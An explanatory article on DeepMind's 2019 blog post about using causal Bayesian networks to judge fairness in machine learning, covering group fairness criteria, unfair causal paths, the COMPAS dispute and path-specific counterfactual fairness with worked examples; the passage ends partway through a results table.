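# DeepMind's 2019 post on causal Bayesian networks and fairer machine learning

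## The 2019 post and the ideas it builds on

*Causal Bayesian Networks*, by Silvia Chiappa and William Isaac, is a short article about fairness in machine learning that the AI company DeepMind published on its blog on 3 October 2019. It concerns systems that learn from past records and then make or inform decisions about people, in fields such as hiring, criminal justice and health care. Chiappa and Isaac mainly argue that comparing a system's outputs across groups is not enough to tell whether the system is fair. An evaluator must also examine how and why a sensitive attribute (a characteristic, such as sex or race, on which a decision should not unfairly depend) influenced the other variables in the data. Otherwise, they argue, the evaluator may judge a harmfully biased system to be fair, or judge a system to be unfair because of harmless differences between groups. To help with this, they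 propose using a causal Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects with a probability distribution for each variable.

The post builds on two research papers. Chiappa and Isaac's *A Causal Bayesian Networks Viewpoint on Fairness* (2019) contains the general argument. The other, *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, sets out a method for correcting a trained model. It exists in two versions, a 2018 preprint by Chiappa and Gillam and a 2019 conference paper by Chiappa.

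Chiappa and Isaac, who wrote the post, have different backgrounds. Chiappa has a degree in mathematics and a doctorate in machine learning. Isaac's doctorate is in political science, and before DeepMind he was a research consultant for a human rights group that specialises in statistics, according to the profile *William Isaac* from the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG). Their backgrounds suit the post, since they hold that tracing the influence of a sensitive attribute takes sociological as well as technical work.

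The post's conclusion names three difficulties: finding a graph that accurately describes how the data arose, dealing with confounding variables, and working out, in complex settings, what would have happened to a person under different circumstances. The first seems the most serious, because everything else depends on having the right graph, and Chiappa and Isaac concede earlier in the post that it may be impossible to find out which causal story lies behind a dataset. In the viewpoint paper, they add that they have not covered these obstacles at all and that users who neglect them risk misusing the framework. The post nonetheless closes with the hope that causal graphs will help people "better align decision systems with society's values". Press coverage added little. KDnuggets' *DeepMind is Using This Old Technique to Evaluate Fairness in Machine Learning*, a trade article from the same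 month, mostly restates the post.

### Three ways to compare groups

A model that learns from a firm's past hiring decisions learns to imitate the people who made them, including their prejudices. Deleting the column for sex or race rarely fixes this. As Chiappa and Gillam point out, the sensitive attribute may correlate with attributes that stay in the data, so a model can pick up much of the same information from a person's neighbourhood, for example.

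Researchers therefore looked for properties they could check in a model's predictions. In their survey chapter *Fairness in Machine Learning*, Oneto and Chiappa (2020) describe three criteria as arguably the most popular. In what follows, A is the sensitive attribute, Y is the actual outcome and Ŷ is the prediction, and each is either 0 or 1. For a bank, for example, Y = 1 means that an applicant would repay a loan, and Ŷ = 1 means that the model predicts repayment, so the bank lends.

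Statistical parity, which many papers call demographic parity, is the requirement that the rate of favourable predictions be the same in each group:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1)

If the bank lends to 60 of every 100 applicants in one group, it must lend to 60 of every 100 in the other, regardless of each group's repayment rate.

Equal error rates are a requirement about mistakes. The false positive rate and the false negative rate must each be the same in both groups:

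P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = 1)

P(Ŷ = 0 | Y = 1, A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 0 | Y = 1, A = 1)

So if the bank turns away one in ten reliable borrowers in one group, it must turn away one in ten in the other, and the share of unreliable borrowers it accepts must also be the same in both groups.

Calibration runs in the opposite direction, from prediction to outcome. People with the same prediction must have the outcome equally often in each group:

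P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = ŷ, A = 0) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = ŷ, A = 1), for ŷ = 0 and ŷ = 1

If 90 per cent of the borrowers the bank accepts from one group repay, 90 per cent of those it accepts from the other must repay too. When a model gives a score instead of a yes or no, authors often reserve "calibration" for the same condition on the score and use "predictive parity" for the condition on everyone above a cut-off.

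These requirements pull against each other. Suppose that each group has 100 applicants, of whom 80 would repay in the first group and only 50 in the second. The model accepts 90 per cent of the people who would repay and 20 per cent of those who would not, in both groups alike, so error rates are equal. The bank then lends to 76 people in the first group and 55 in the second, and statistical parity fails. Of those borrowers about 95 per cent repay in the first group and 82 per cent in the second, so calibration fails as well. An appendix to the viewpoint paper contains the general proof: if error rates are equal, calibration can hold only when both groups have the same underlying rate of the outcome. (There is an exception, which Chiappa and Isaac rely on elsewhere in the paper. A model that never errs satisfies both criteria whatever the underlying rates.)

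The most important point for the post is that all three formulas contain only A, Y and Ŷ. They therefore can't show why 80 people repay in one group and 50 in the other. Employers may discriminate against the second group, which lowers its incomes. The bank's staff may have recorded late payments more strictly for one group than for the other, so that the 50 is partly an artefact. Or the groups may differ in age, for reasons nobody would object to. All three explanations fit the same table of numbers, so a criterion computed from the table alone gives the same result for each. Chiappa and Gillam had already complained in 2018 that such criteria risk confusing correlation with causation and cannot separate the different ways in which a sensitive attribute might affect a decision.

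### Causal Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network is a graph whose nodes are variables and whose arrows represent statistical dependence. It has no cycles: nobody can follow the arrows from a node and arrive back at it. If an arrow runs from one node to another, the first is a parent of the second. Each node comes with a probability distribution given its parents, and the joint distribution of all the variables is the product of these pieces:

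p(X₁, …, Xₙ) = p(X₁ | pa(X₁)) × … × p(Xₙ | pa(Xₙ))

Here pa(X) means the parents of X. The network is causal when its arrows represent direct causal influence, so that the graph describes how the data came about.

In the viewpoint paper Chiappa and Isaac illustrate the difference this makes with exercise, age and heart health. Age influences how much people exercise, age also influences the heart, and exercise influences the heart. The product formula gives

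p(age, exercise, heart) = p(age) × p(exercise | age) × p(heart | age, exercise)

A path is any sequence of linked nodes, whichever way the arrows point. The path exercise → heart is causal because its arrow points from cause to effect. In the non-causal path exercise ← age → heart, age is a confounder, a common cause that would make exercise and heart health correlate even if exercise had no effect on the heart.

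An invented example shows how far this can mislead. Half the population is young and half is old, and 80 per cent of the young exercise but only 20 per cent of the old do. Among the young, 90 per cent of those who exercise have healthy hearts, against 80 per cent of those who do not. Among the old, the figures are 60 and 50 per cent. Exercise therefore adds ten percentage points in each age group. But in the population as a whole, 84 per cent of people who exercise have healthy hearts, against 56 per cent of those who do not. This gap is 28 points, mostly because people who exercise tend to be younger.

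That comparison is observation. Intervention means setting everybody's exercise to a chosen level regardless of age. In the graph, one deletes the arrow from age to exercise, fixes exercise at the chosen value and leaves the other distributions alone. The probability of a healthy heart is then

Σ p(heart | exercise, age) × p(age), summing over ages

The observational calculation differs only in its last factor, which would be p(age | exercise), the age mix among people who actually exercise that much. For the invented population, intervention gives 75 per cent with exercise and 65 per cent without, which recovers the true ten-point difference. The interventional calculation assumes modularity, which means that one causal mechanism can change while the others stay the same.

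The sum above is an example of back-door adjustment. A back-door path begins with an arrow pointing into the supposed cause, as exercise ← age → heart does. Researchers can estimate a causal effect from observations by adjusting for a set of variables that blocks every such path and includes no effects of the cause. This would not work here if age were missing from the records. For many graphs with unobserved confounders, Chiappa and Isaac note, the only way to learn the effect is to carry out the intervention and collect new data, which is hard to imagine when the cause is a person's race.

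Adjusting for every available variable doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose a hospital admits people for heart disease or broken legs, which are uncorrelated in the general population. The two conditions will be correlated among its patients, because a patient without a broken leg probably has heart disease. Admission is a collider, a node that two arrows on a path point into. A path through a collider transmits no correlation unless the analysis conditions on the collider or one of its effects. Conditioning on any other node on a path blocks the path.

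Both these methods and their use in studying discrimination predate 2019. The computer scientist Judea Pearl had analysed the alleged sex bias in Berkeley's graduate admissions in causal terms by 2000, and Chiappa and Gillam cited nine recent papers that recommended a causal approach to fairness. One was the 2017 work by Matt Kusner and colleagues on counterfactual fairness, which defines a decision about a person as fair if it would have been the same had that person's sensitive attribute been different and its effects changed accordingly.

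### DeepMind's fairness research, 2017 to 2020

DeepMind's public statements about fairness began in general terms. On 3 October 2017, two years to the day before the post, the company opened a research unit on ethics. Legassick and Harding (2017), in *Why we launched DeepMind Ethics & Society*, wrote that "technology is not value neutral" and pointed to the journalist Julia Angwin's study of racism in criminal justice algorithms. TechCentral.ie reported in *Google's DeepMind launches ethics unit* that fairness was among the unit's key ethical challenges. That December, DeepMind's review of the year, *2017* (2017), mentioned a public session on algorithmic bias with Joy Buolamwini of the Algorithmic Justice League, and plans to examine bias and discrimination with the Partnership on AI, an industry and civil society body. The post's two authors appeared in an episode of DeepMind's *The Podcast*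 (2019) on ethics and bias a month before the post.

The technical work started with the February 2018 preprint, in which Chiappa and Gillam proposed path-specific counterfactual fairness. Unlike the definition of Kusner and colleagues, theirs holds only the unfair routes from the sensitive attribute to the decision against a system. Chiappa published a version alone in July 2019, in the proceedings of the AI conference AAAI, with the same aim. Its abstract describes the technique as a relative of the variational autoencoder, a kind of neural network that infers hidden variables from data. The viewpoint paper with Isaac, also from July 2019, applies causal graphs to the dispute over COMPAS, a risk assessment tool in American courts.

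That same month, Jiang, Pacchiano and colleagues (2019) published a different line of research in *Wasserstein Fair Classification*, co-written by Chiappa, which addressed a weakness of statistical parity. Many classifiers give each person a score between 0 and 1 and accept everyone above a threshold, so parity can hold at one threshold but not at another. Suppose one group has two members, with scores of 0.2 and 0.6, and another has two, with scores of 0.4 and 0.9. A threshold of 0.5 accepts half of each group, but a threshold of 0.3 accepts half of the first group and all of the second. Jiang and colleagues therefore required the entire distribution of scores to be the same in every group, a condition they named strong demographic parity.

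To do this, Jiang and colleagues moved each group's scores to a common distribution using optimal transport, which turns one distribution into another with the least total movement. The average distance the scores move is then the Wasserstein-1 distance. In the small example it is 0.25, since 0.2 moves to 0.4 and 0.6 to 0.9. They proved that this distance also equals the gap between the groups' acceptance rates, averaged over all thresholds, and the expected share of yes-or-no predictions that the move would flip. The best common target is therefore the groups' barycentre, the distribution with the smallest total distance to all of them, weighted by group size. Moving every group's scores there achieves parity at every threshold and changes the fewest predictions on average. They offered one method that builds the constraint into training and a simpler one that adjusts the scores afterwards,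 and reported better results than earlier approaches on four benchmark datasets.

Strong demographic parity is somewhat at odds with the viewpoint paper. It removes all dependence on the sensitive attribute, legitimate or otherwise, so by Chiappa and Isaac's argument it suits only cases where all of the attribute's influence is unfair. Chiappa, Jiang and colleagues (2020) addressed this problem in a follow-up, *A General Approach to Fairness with Optimal Transport*. They extended the 2019 method to nonlinear models and to predicting quantities as well as classes. They also observed that in many cases one might want to remove only some of the attribute's influence, and defined a version of the distributional requirement that applies only to unfair causal paths. Finally, they used transport to correct a flaw in the counterfactual method, which depends on estimates of each person's individual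 variation. Those estimates should be independent of the sensitive attribute, but in practice they usually are not.

Oneto and Chiappa's 2020 survey chapter brings the two lines of work together. They also describe ways to learn representations of data that stay fair when a model moves to a new task, and models that do not need the sensitive attribute once in use, which matters where the law forbids using it. They call causal graphs "an essential tool", whereas the post called them "a flexible tool". But they still warn that a wrong graph, or poor estimates of its distributions, can make the measure of unfairness imprecise.

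Chiappa and Isaac, who wrote the post, stayed with DeepMind, now Google DeepMind, for years afterwards. Chiappa leads its Causal Intelligence team and is an honorary professor at University College London. Isaac has worked on how to test generative AI and co-wrote *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025), which argues that fixed benchmarks cannot show how such systems will perform in different domains or for different groups of users.

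## Unfairness as an unfair causal path

In the viewpoint paper, Chiappa and Isaac define unfairness as a property of data, independent of any model. A dataset is unfair if its causal graph contains an unfair causal path from the sensitive attribute A to the outcome Y or to another variable in the data. The path can be unfair because of the arrow leaving A or a later arrow.

The post's main example is a college admissions process inspired by the Berkeley case. The college bases admission (Y) on an applicant's qualifications (Q) and choice of department (D), so arrows run from Q and D to Y. Sex (A) influences both the choice of department (A → D) and the decision itself (A → Y). Two causal paths therefore lead from sex to admission. Along the direct path A → Y, the college treats a man and a woman differently even though they have the same qualifications and applied to the same department.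 Along A → D → Y, women get in less often because they apply more often to departments with low admission rates.

The direct path is unfair however one tells the story. The indirect path depends on how women came to choose their departments and on how the college sets admission rates. In the post, Chiappa and Isaac describe three possibilities:

| What happened | A → Y | A → D | D → Y |
|---|---|---|---|
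| Women freely chose departments with low admission rates | unfair | fair | fair |
| Historical or cultural pressure steered women to those departments | unfair | unfair | partly unfair |
| The college lowered admission rates in departments that women freely chose | unfair | fair | partly unfair |

D → Y is never wholly unfair, since it also carries men's department choices and ordinary differences in the number of places. Social pressure is the hardest case to judge. In the paper, Chiappa and Isaac accept that rejections due to department choice could be fair with respect to the college's responsibility but unfair with respect to society's.

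The arrows are the same in every row, so an evaluator can use the graph to decide which questions to ask about the college but cannot answer them from the graph alone.

### Matching the criterion to the paths

Chiappa and Isaac use this definition to argue that choosing a fairness criterion requires first judging which paths are fair. Their premise is that a fair prediction Ŷ may carry the fair influence of A on Y but none of the unfair influence. Statistical parity removes both kinds of influence, so it suits cases in which every path from A to Y is unfair. Equal error rates and calibration restrict only how Ŷ and Y may disagree, so they let any influence of A on Y pass into Ŷ and are acceptable only if every path is fair. If the college penalises women directly but they choose their departments freely, none of the three criteria is right.

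In an invented example, men and women are equally qualified. 80 per cent of the men apply to a department that is easy to get into and 20 per cent to a hard one, while 30 per cent of the women apply to the easy department and 70 per cent to the hard one. The easy department admits 60 per cent of its male applicants and 50 per cent of its female applicants. The hard department admits 20 per cent of its male applicants and 10 per cent of its female applicants. Overall, 52 per cent of men (0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 20) and 22 per cent of women (0.3 × 50 + 0.7 × 10) get in.

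A model that copies these decisions perfectly makes no errors, so it passes the tests of equal error rates and calibration. But it also lowers a woman's chance of admission by ten percentage points in each department, as the college did.

A model that treats women as the college treated men within each department would admit 32 per cent of women (0.3 × 60 + 0.7 × 20). This removes the direct penalty, but the rate is still 20 points below the men's 52 per cent, so the model fails statistical parity. Rejecting the model because of that gap is a mistake if women chose their departments freely, but correct if social pressure pushed them there, since the gap is then unfair as well.

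The corrected model also fails the test of equal error rates. Suppose that, of every 100 women who apply, it admits the 22 whom the college admitted and 10 more. Measured against the college's old decisions, those 10 are false positives. The false positive rate is therefore 13 per cent for women (10 of the 78 the college rejected) and zero for men. A regulator who relied on equal error rates would approve the biased model and reject the corrected one.

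Later work suggests that equal error rates are a poor test of fairness even when the data contain nothing unfair. Suppose that in each of two groups, 80 per cent of people with savings repay their loans and 20 per cent of people without savings do. In one group 80 people in 100 have savings, and in the other 20 do. A bank that knows only whether applicants have savings does best to lend to those who do. It will refuse 4 of the 68 people who would repay in the richer group (6 per cent) and 16 of the 32 in the poorer group (50 per cent), although it applies the same rule to both groups. Its decisions are still calibrated, since 80 per cent of the people it lends to repay in both groups.

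In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) analyzed the best possible predictor under six causal graphs, each with a different account of why groups differ. Equal error rates followed under only one graph, and only when the model did not use group membership as an input. In that graph, the outcome causes the features, as a disease causes symptoms, and the groups differ only in how common the outcome is. Calibration held under all six graphs when the model used group membership. When it did not, calibration was guaranteed only if the groups differed in their features and the same features led to the same outcomes in each group.

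Pfohl and colleagues still want evaluators to compare groups. They propose comparing a group's results with those of the whole population, reweighted to have the group's mix of features, outcomes or risk scores. If the gap disappears, the difference in mix explains it. On US census data, differences in features explained more of the performance gaps between racial and ethnic groups in predicting income than in predicting who had public health insurance. But they warn that a gap can also disappear when the model is bad. Their analysis also assumes accurate labels and representative data, an assumption Chiappa and Isaac reject in the case they care about most.

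### COMPAS

COMPAS, a commercial tool made by Equivant (formerly Northpointe), predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. It gives each defendant a score from 1 to 10, based on a 137-point assessment and on facts such as age and prior arrests. Court officials see 1 to 4 as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high.

In 2016 journalists at ProPublica examined its use in Broward County, Florida, and concluded that it was biased against black defendants. White defendants' scores clustered at the low end, while black defendants' scores were spread fairly evenly from 1 to 10. The error rates differed too. Chiappa and Isaac give these figures:

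| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended | 52% | 39% |
| Rated medium or high risk | 58% | 33% |
| Rated medium or high among those who did not reoffend (false positives) | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| Rated low among those who did reoffend (false negatives) | 28.0% | 47.7% |

Equivant replied that the scores were calibrated at the important cut-offs. Later analyses confirmed this, and also showed that COMPAS could not have satisfied both sides, because the two groups' reoffending rates differ. Write p for the share of a group that reoffends, FPR for the false positive rate and FNR for the false negative rate. Among defendants rated medium or high, the share who go on to reoffend is

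(1 − FNR) × p / [(1 − FNR) × p + FPR × (1 − p)]

With the figures in the table, this comes to about 63 per cent for black defendants and 59 per cent for white defendants, which is fairly close. If both error rates were 35 per cent for each group, the shares would be 67 and 54 per cent, so equalising the errors would make calibration much worse.

Chiappa and Isaac call this incompatibility "irrelevant" if race influences recorded reoffending through unfair causal paths, because equal error rates and calibration would then both be the wrong criteria. Many researchers had taken it as a basic limit on what fair machine learning can achieve. American police concentrate patrols and stops in a small number of neighbourhoods, often ones with mostly non-white and poor residents. The records contain arrests or convictions, not offences, so a person in a heavily policed area is more likely to appear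 in them as a reoffender. Neighbourhood is not in the data, so the graph shows this effect of race as a direct path from race to recorded reoffending. Another path runs through the number of prior arrests.

The first half of this seems right. If the arrest records are tainted, being calibrated to them is no defence for Equivant, and equal error rates measured against them would not have been much of an achievement either. But "irrelevant" goes too far. Chiappa and Isaac rely on research about policing in general, offer their graph only as a possible one, and do not estimate how much of the 13-point gap in reoffending comes from unfair policing. If fair policing would have cut the gap to 4 points, a tool that predicted the corrected outcome would still face the same conflict between equal error rates and calibration, though a smaller one. The conflict goes away only if the whole gap comes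 from unfair treatment.

### When a fair outcome yields an unfair prediction

Chiappa and Isaac also show that a model can make unfair predictions even when the outcome it predicts is fair, which is why their definition covers paths to variables other than Y.

A hypothetical music degree has a test at the start (X) and another at the end (Y). Musical aptitude (M), which nobody records, raises both scores. The first test discriminates against women, giving them lower marks than equally gifted men, but the final test is fair. The only path from sex (A) to the final score is A → X ← M → Y. The collider X blocks this path, so final scores do not depend on sex. But using the first test to predict the final score means conditioning on X, which opens the path. A model that does this treats a woman's low mark as a sign of low aptitude, so its predictions reflect the discrimination in the first test.

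In the linear case the algebra is short. Let X = αA + βM and Y = γM, where A and M are independent and scaled to have mean square 1. The best linear prediction from X alone is

Ŷ = γβ(αA + βM) / (α² + β²)

which still contains A. If the model may also use A, the best prediction is (γ/β)X − (αγ/β)A. Substituting for X gives γM, which is exactly Y. The model uses its knowledge of the applicant's sex to subtract the discrimination. Hiding the sensitive attribute from a model, a policy known as fairness through unawareness, would here cause the unfairness it is meant to prevent.

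Ashurst, Carey and colleagues (2022), in *Why Fair Labels Can Yield Unfair Predictions*, turned the example into a general theory; Chiappa was one of the group. They measure how much unfairness a model adds by taking the gap between groups in its average prediction and subtracting the gap in the actual outcome:

|E(Ŷ | A = 1) − E(Ŷ | A = 0)| − |E(Y | A = 1) − E(Y | A = 0)|

In their version of the music degree example, half the men and half the women are gifted. The final test is passed by 95 per cent of gifted students and 5 per cent of the others, so men and women pass it equally often. The first test is passed by all gifted men, 90 per cent of gifted women and 5 per cent of the other students. A model trained only on the first test result predicts a final pass rate 4 percentage points lower for women than for men, or 5 points lower if it must answer yes or no. Adding sex as an input removes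 the gap in predicted probabilities.

This raises the predicted chance from 0.10 to 0.14 for women who failed the first test, but lowers it from 0.905 to 0.903 for women who passed, because a pass is slightly weaker evidence of aptitude for a woman than for a man. Ashurst and colleagues concede that gifted women who passed may find that unfair.

They proved that a model can have an incentive to widen the gap only if some feature useful for prediction is statistically connected to the sensitive attribute, a condition that is easily met. The incentive disappears if the model can use the sensitive attribute and is trained with a loss, such as mean squared error, that rewards predicting the average outcome. With yes-or-no predictions, the incentive can remain even when the model can use the sensitive attribute. In one of their examples, 51 per cent of maths graduates and 49 per cent of statistics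 graduates pass a hiring test, and most of the maths graduates are men. The pass rates of men and women differ by about one point, but a model limited to yes-or-no predictions accepts every maths graduate and no statistics graduate, which widens the gap to 60 points. In randomly generated models that met the conditions, the added gap exceeded one point in 20 per cent of cases with yes-or-no scoring and in 16 per cent with scoring that rewards predicting the average outcome.

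Another example complicates the definition of unfairness by paths. Reviewers score CVs, valuing maths and statistics degrees equally at 5 points, but they add a point for men and take one off for women. A model is trained to imitate their scores but is given only the degree. If 80 per cent of mathematicians are men and 80 per cent of statisticians are women, it will score maths at 5.6 and statistics at 4.4. The path from sex through degree to the score now carries some of the reviewers' prejudice, even though a degree is a reasonable thing to judge an applicant on. In the original scores, that prejudice ran entirely along the direct path from sex to score. The overall gap between men and women has shrunk, so a comparison of averages would suggest that the model had improved matters. Anyone who labels paths as fair or unfair in the data therefore has to check the same paths again in the trained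 model, and a method that suppresses an unfair path may shift its effect onto a fair one.

### Are back-door paths harmless?

The definition covers only causal paths, so it excludes back-door paths into A, which Chiappa and Isaac say are not problematic. In their example, an applicant's education influences both religious belief and the hiring decision. Suppose 30 per cent of believers and 50 per cent of non-believers have a degree, and a firm hires 60 per cent of applicants with a degree and 20 per cent of those without. It will hire 32 per cent of believers and 40 per cent of non-believers. But the firm considered only education, so changing an applicant's religion would not have changed the decision.

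*Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018) reports that fairness researchers who use causal definitions generally permit such paths, because they are not effects of the sensitive attribute. *Fair Enough?* (2023) makes the same distinction, saying that spurious effects come causally before the attribute.

Zhang and Bareinboim (2018), in *Fairness in Decision-Making*, measure them all the same. Their spurious effect is

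P(Y₀ = 1 | A = 1) − P(Y₀ = 1 | A = 0)

where Y₀ is the outcome a person would have had with A set to 0. Everybody now has the same value of A, so any difference that remains between the groups must come through back-door paths. In the hiring example it is the entire 8 points. Zhang and Bareinboim's "causal explanation formula" splits the observed gap between two groups into direct, indirect and spurious parts. Chiappa and Isaac derive a similar split in their own paper, so the disagreement is over what the spurious part means for fairness.

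Measuring the spurious effect is useful in practice even if the effect is harmless. In a small worked example in the *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (2020), the direct effect counts against women by one sixth and the spurious effect favours them by one sixth, so a raw comparison of the groups could miss the discrimination.

But back-door paths are probably not always harmless. Suppose the firm asks for a degree because it knows this will keep believers out. The college does the same thing when it lowers admission rates in departments that women choose, which Chiappa and Isaac call unfair. The firm's requirement avoids being classed as unfair only because the arrow runs from education to religion. If religious communities discouraged their members from going to university, the arrow would point the other way and the same 8 points would travel along a causal path.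 Pfohl and colleagues do not treat group membership as a direct cause of anything, but link it to the other variables through unobserved common causes. In graphs like theirs, nothing could count as unfair under the definition by causal paths.

In *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025) inferred a causal graph from ProPublica's COMPAS data, using a discovery algorithm and some background assumptions. The graph has no causal path from race to the risk score. Black defendants were about 25 percentage points more likely than others to score above 5, but on this graph the whole difference is spurious. If the graph is right, COMPAS would have no unfair causal path from race to the score and would satisfy Kusner and colleagues' definition of counterfactual fairness.

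Rho and colleagues still call it unfair. They argue that a back-door path might be excusable if the outcome were actual reoffending, but that an algorithm's score is different because the algorithm may be able to infer the hidden common cause, such as a defendant's postcode, and use it against black defendants. That seems a good reason not to dismiss back-door paths when the variables along them are unknown. It is less certain that the 25 points are a purely spurious effect. Rho and colleagues warn that their result depends on the graph and that another discovery algorithm could produce a somewhat different one. In Chiappa and Isaac's graph, unlike theirs, race influences the number of prior arrests. COMPAS takes prior arrests into account, so at least part of the gap would be causal on that graph.

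## How path-specific counterfactual fairness works and what its tests showed

Once evaluators have judged which causal paths are unfair, they can use the graph to calculate how large a gap those paths produce between groups. With stronger assumptions, they can also work out what a decision about one person would have been without the unfair paths.

### Measuring unfairness in a population

The measure for a whole population is the path-specific effect, the average change in an outcome when one changes the sensitive attribute along chosen causal paths only. In the admissions example, let a stand for female and ā for male. Chiappa and Isaac write the effect along the direct path A → Y as

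E[Y_a(D_ā)] − E[Y_ā]

E means the average over all applicants. Y_ā is the decision when A is male along every path. Y_a(D_ā) is the decision when the college treats applicants as it treats women, but the applicants choose departments as men do.

In the invented college, 52 per cent of men and 22 per cent of women are admitted. If applicants were treated as women but chose departments as men do, 42 per cent would be admitted (0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 10), so the direct effect, measured from the men's rate, is −10 percentage points. If they were treated as men but chose departments as women do, 32 per cent would be admitted, so the effect through department is −20 points. The two effects add up to the whole gap of −30 points.

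They add up exactly only because the penalty is ten points in both departments. Suppose the easy department admitted 40 per cent of women instead of 50. The direct effect would then be −18 points if applicants chose departments as men do, but −13 points if they chose as women do. Chiappa and Isaac mention both versions of the definition. An auditor who reports a single figure for direct discrimination has therefore, perhaps unknowingly, chosen to base it on either men's or women's choices of department.

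If all the relationships are linear, this problem does not arise, and the calculation only requires multiplying the coefficients along each unfair path and adding the products.

### Correcting a decision about one person

An average can come out at zero in a college that penalises women in one department and favours them in another. Nor can a rejected woman learn from it whether she would otherwise have got in. For individuals, Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, express their requirement of counterfactual fairness as

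P(Ŷ_a = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_ā = y | X = x, A = a)

for every possible prediction y, where X is the rest of the person's record. Both sides concern the same woman, but on the right-hand side her sex and everything it influenced are different.

Kusner and colleagues proved that a model is always counterfactually fair if it uses only variables that the sensitive attribute does not influence. For the college, this would mean ignoring an applicant's choice of department, which is too strict if women chose freely. They accepted that some cases call for a version limited to certain paths. Chiappa and Gillam supplied one, path-specific counterfactual fairness, which changes the sensitive attribute only along the unfair paths. In the college example, it keeps a woman's choice of department the same and tests whether the college would have admitted her to that department if she had been a man.

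The calculation has three steps: infer what is particular to the person, change A along the unfair paths, and recompute the decision. Suppose that a college's entrance test is unfair to women and that the college then penalises them again:

Q = 60 − 5A + ε

decision score = Q − 4A

A is 1 for women and 0 for men, and the college admits anyone who scores at least 72. The term ε stands for everything else about an applicant that affects the test result, such as ability and preparation.

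A woman with a test result of 70 has a decision score of 66, so the college rejects her. Her remainder is 70 − 60 + 5 = 15. With A set to 0 along both unfair paths, her test result becomes 60 + 15 = 75. Her decision score is also 75, so the college admits her. Removing only the direct penalty would have left her score at 70, still below the threshold. Chiappa and Isaac's general rule is to keep the variables that A does not influence or influences only fairly, and to replace the others with corrected versions.

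Auditing a past decision requires one more remainder, which covers whatever else affected the college's score. If the college had given this woman 61 instead of 66, that remainder would be −5 and her corrected score would be 70. She would have failed either way, so the rejection counts as fair, even though discrimination lowered her score by nine points.

In this linear example every woman gets the same nine-point correction, which is the path-specific effect with its sign reversed. In other models the correction can vary from woman to woman. If the test took 10 per cent off women's marks, a woman with 63 should have had 70, a correction of seven points, and a woman with 81 should have had 90, a correction of nine.

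### Non-linear data and wrong models

Real records rarely follow such simple equations. For each variable that needs correcting, Chiappa's 2019 version of the method replaces ε with a latent variable, a hidden quantity that a variational autoencoder infers. An encoder network takes a person's record without the outcome and produces a probability distribution over the latent variables. Other networks learn to generate each variable from its parents in the graph and its own latent variable. Chiappa trains all the networks together to maximise a lower bound on the probability of the observed data.

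To make a prediction for a woman, the program draws 500 samples of the latent values from the encoder. For each sample, it regenerates the unfairly influenced variables with A set to male on the unfair arrows. It then averages the resulting predictions.

If the model's equations are wrong, discrimination can end up in the remainder, the part that is supposed to describe the individual. Suppose the entrance test lowers older women's results by ten points and doesn't affect younger women's. If the two groups are the same size, a model that allows only one penalty for all women will estimate it at five points. For an older woman with a result of 70 and a true remainder of 20, the model infers a remainder of 15 and corrects her result to 75 instead of 80. It wrongly attributes the other five points she lost to lower ability rather than discrimination. It also adds five points to younger women's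 results, although the test took none away.

Such errors leave a trace, because the inferred remainders are more spread out among women than among men. Chiappa therefore adds a penalty to the training objective for any difference between the two distributions:

penalty = β × (similarity among women + similarity among men − 2 × similarity between women and men)

Each similarity is an average over pairs of latent values, and the bracket is close to zero when the two distributions match. A larger β forces a closer match, but the encoder may achieve it by discarding details about people, including some that are fair to use.

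Even a perfect match does not prove that the individual corrections are right. Suppose that women's test results follow 55 − ε instead of 55 + ε, and that any value of ε is as likely as its negative. Both equations produce the same spread of results for women, and the remainders match men's in both. Yet the woman with 70 would have scored 75 as a man under one equation and 45 under the other. The second equation is implausible, but the data cannot rule it out, so individual corrections always rest on an assumption about how a person's result would change if their sex were different.

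### Constrained training

Nabi and Shpitser (2017), in *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, had already proposed a method that needs only the average effect. They fit the model that makes the data most probable, on condition that the unfair path-specific effect stays between chosen limits:

maximise likelihood(α) subject to l ≤ PSE(α) ≤ u

Here α stands for the model's parameters and PSE for the path-specific effect. Nabi and Shpitser think of the result as a "fair world" that is as close as possible to the real one. New cases are difficult because a new job applicant's record, for example, comes from the real world and may already reflect discrimination. There is no unique answer to what the record would have been in the fair world, so they average over the possibilities. *Optimal Training of Fair Predictive Models* (2019) returns to the problem of new cases.

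In the entrance test example, this means ignoring the applicant's own test result. Women with remainders of 15 and −15 both get a predicted score of 60, and with a threshold of 72 the college would admit nobody. Nabi and Shpitser consider some such loss unavoidable, because making the most effective use of the information causes the discrimination. Chiappa replies that the remainder is fair information and worth keeping. That seems right when the equations are credible, but when they are not, Nabi and Shpitser's caution makes more sense.

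The loss in accuracy can be small. On ProPublica's COMPAS data, Nabi and Shpitser treated only the direct path from race to reoffending as unfair. In their unconstrained model, changing a defendant's race from white to black along that path multiplied the odds of reoffending by 1.3. Keeping this figure between 0.95 and 1.05 lowered accuracy from 67.8 to 66.4 per cent, whereas removing race from the model lowered it to 64.0 per cent. *Fair Risk Minimization under Causal Path-Specific Effect Constraints* (2024) still uses this view of unfairness.

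### The tests

Chiappa and Gillam tested their method on three datasets in 2018, and Chiappa repeated two of the tests in 2019 with a revised version. The table gives the 2018 result for Berkeley and the 2019 results for the other two datasets.

| Dataset | Accuracy without correction | Accuracy with correction | Accuracy of always guessing the larger class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley admissions, with bias added | 71.6% | 67.1% | not reported |
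| Adult (income) | 82.7% | about 78% at the level judged fair | about 76% |
| German Credit | 76.0% | 76.0% | 70% |

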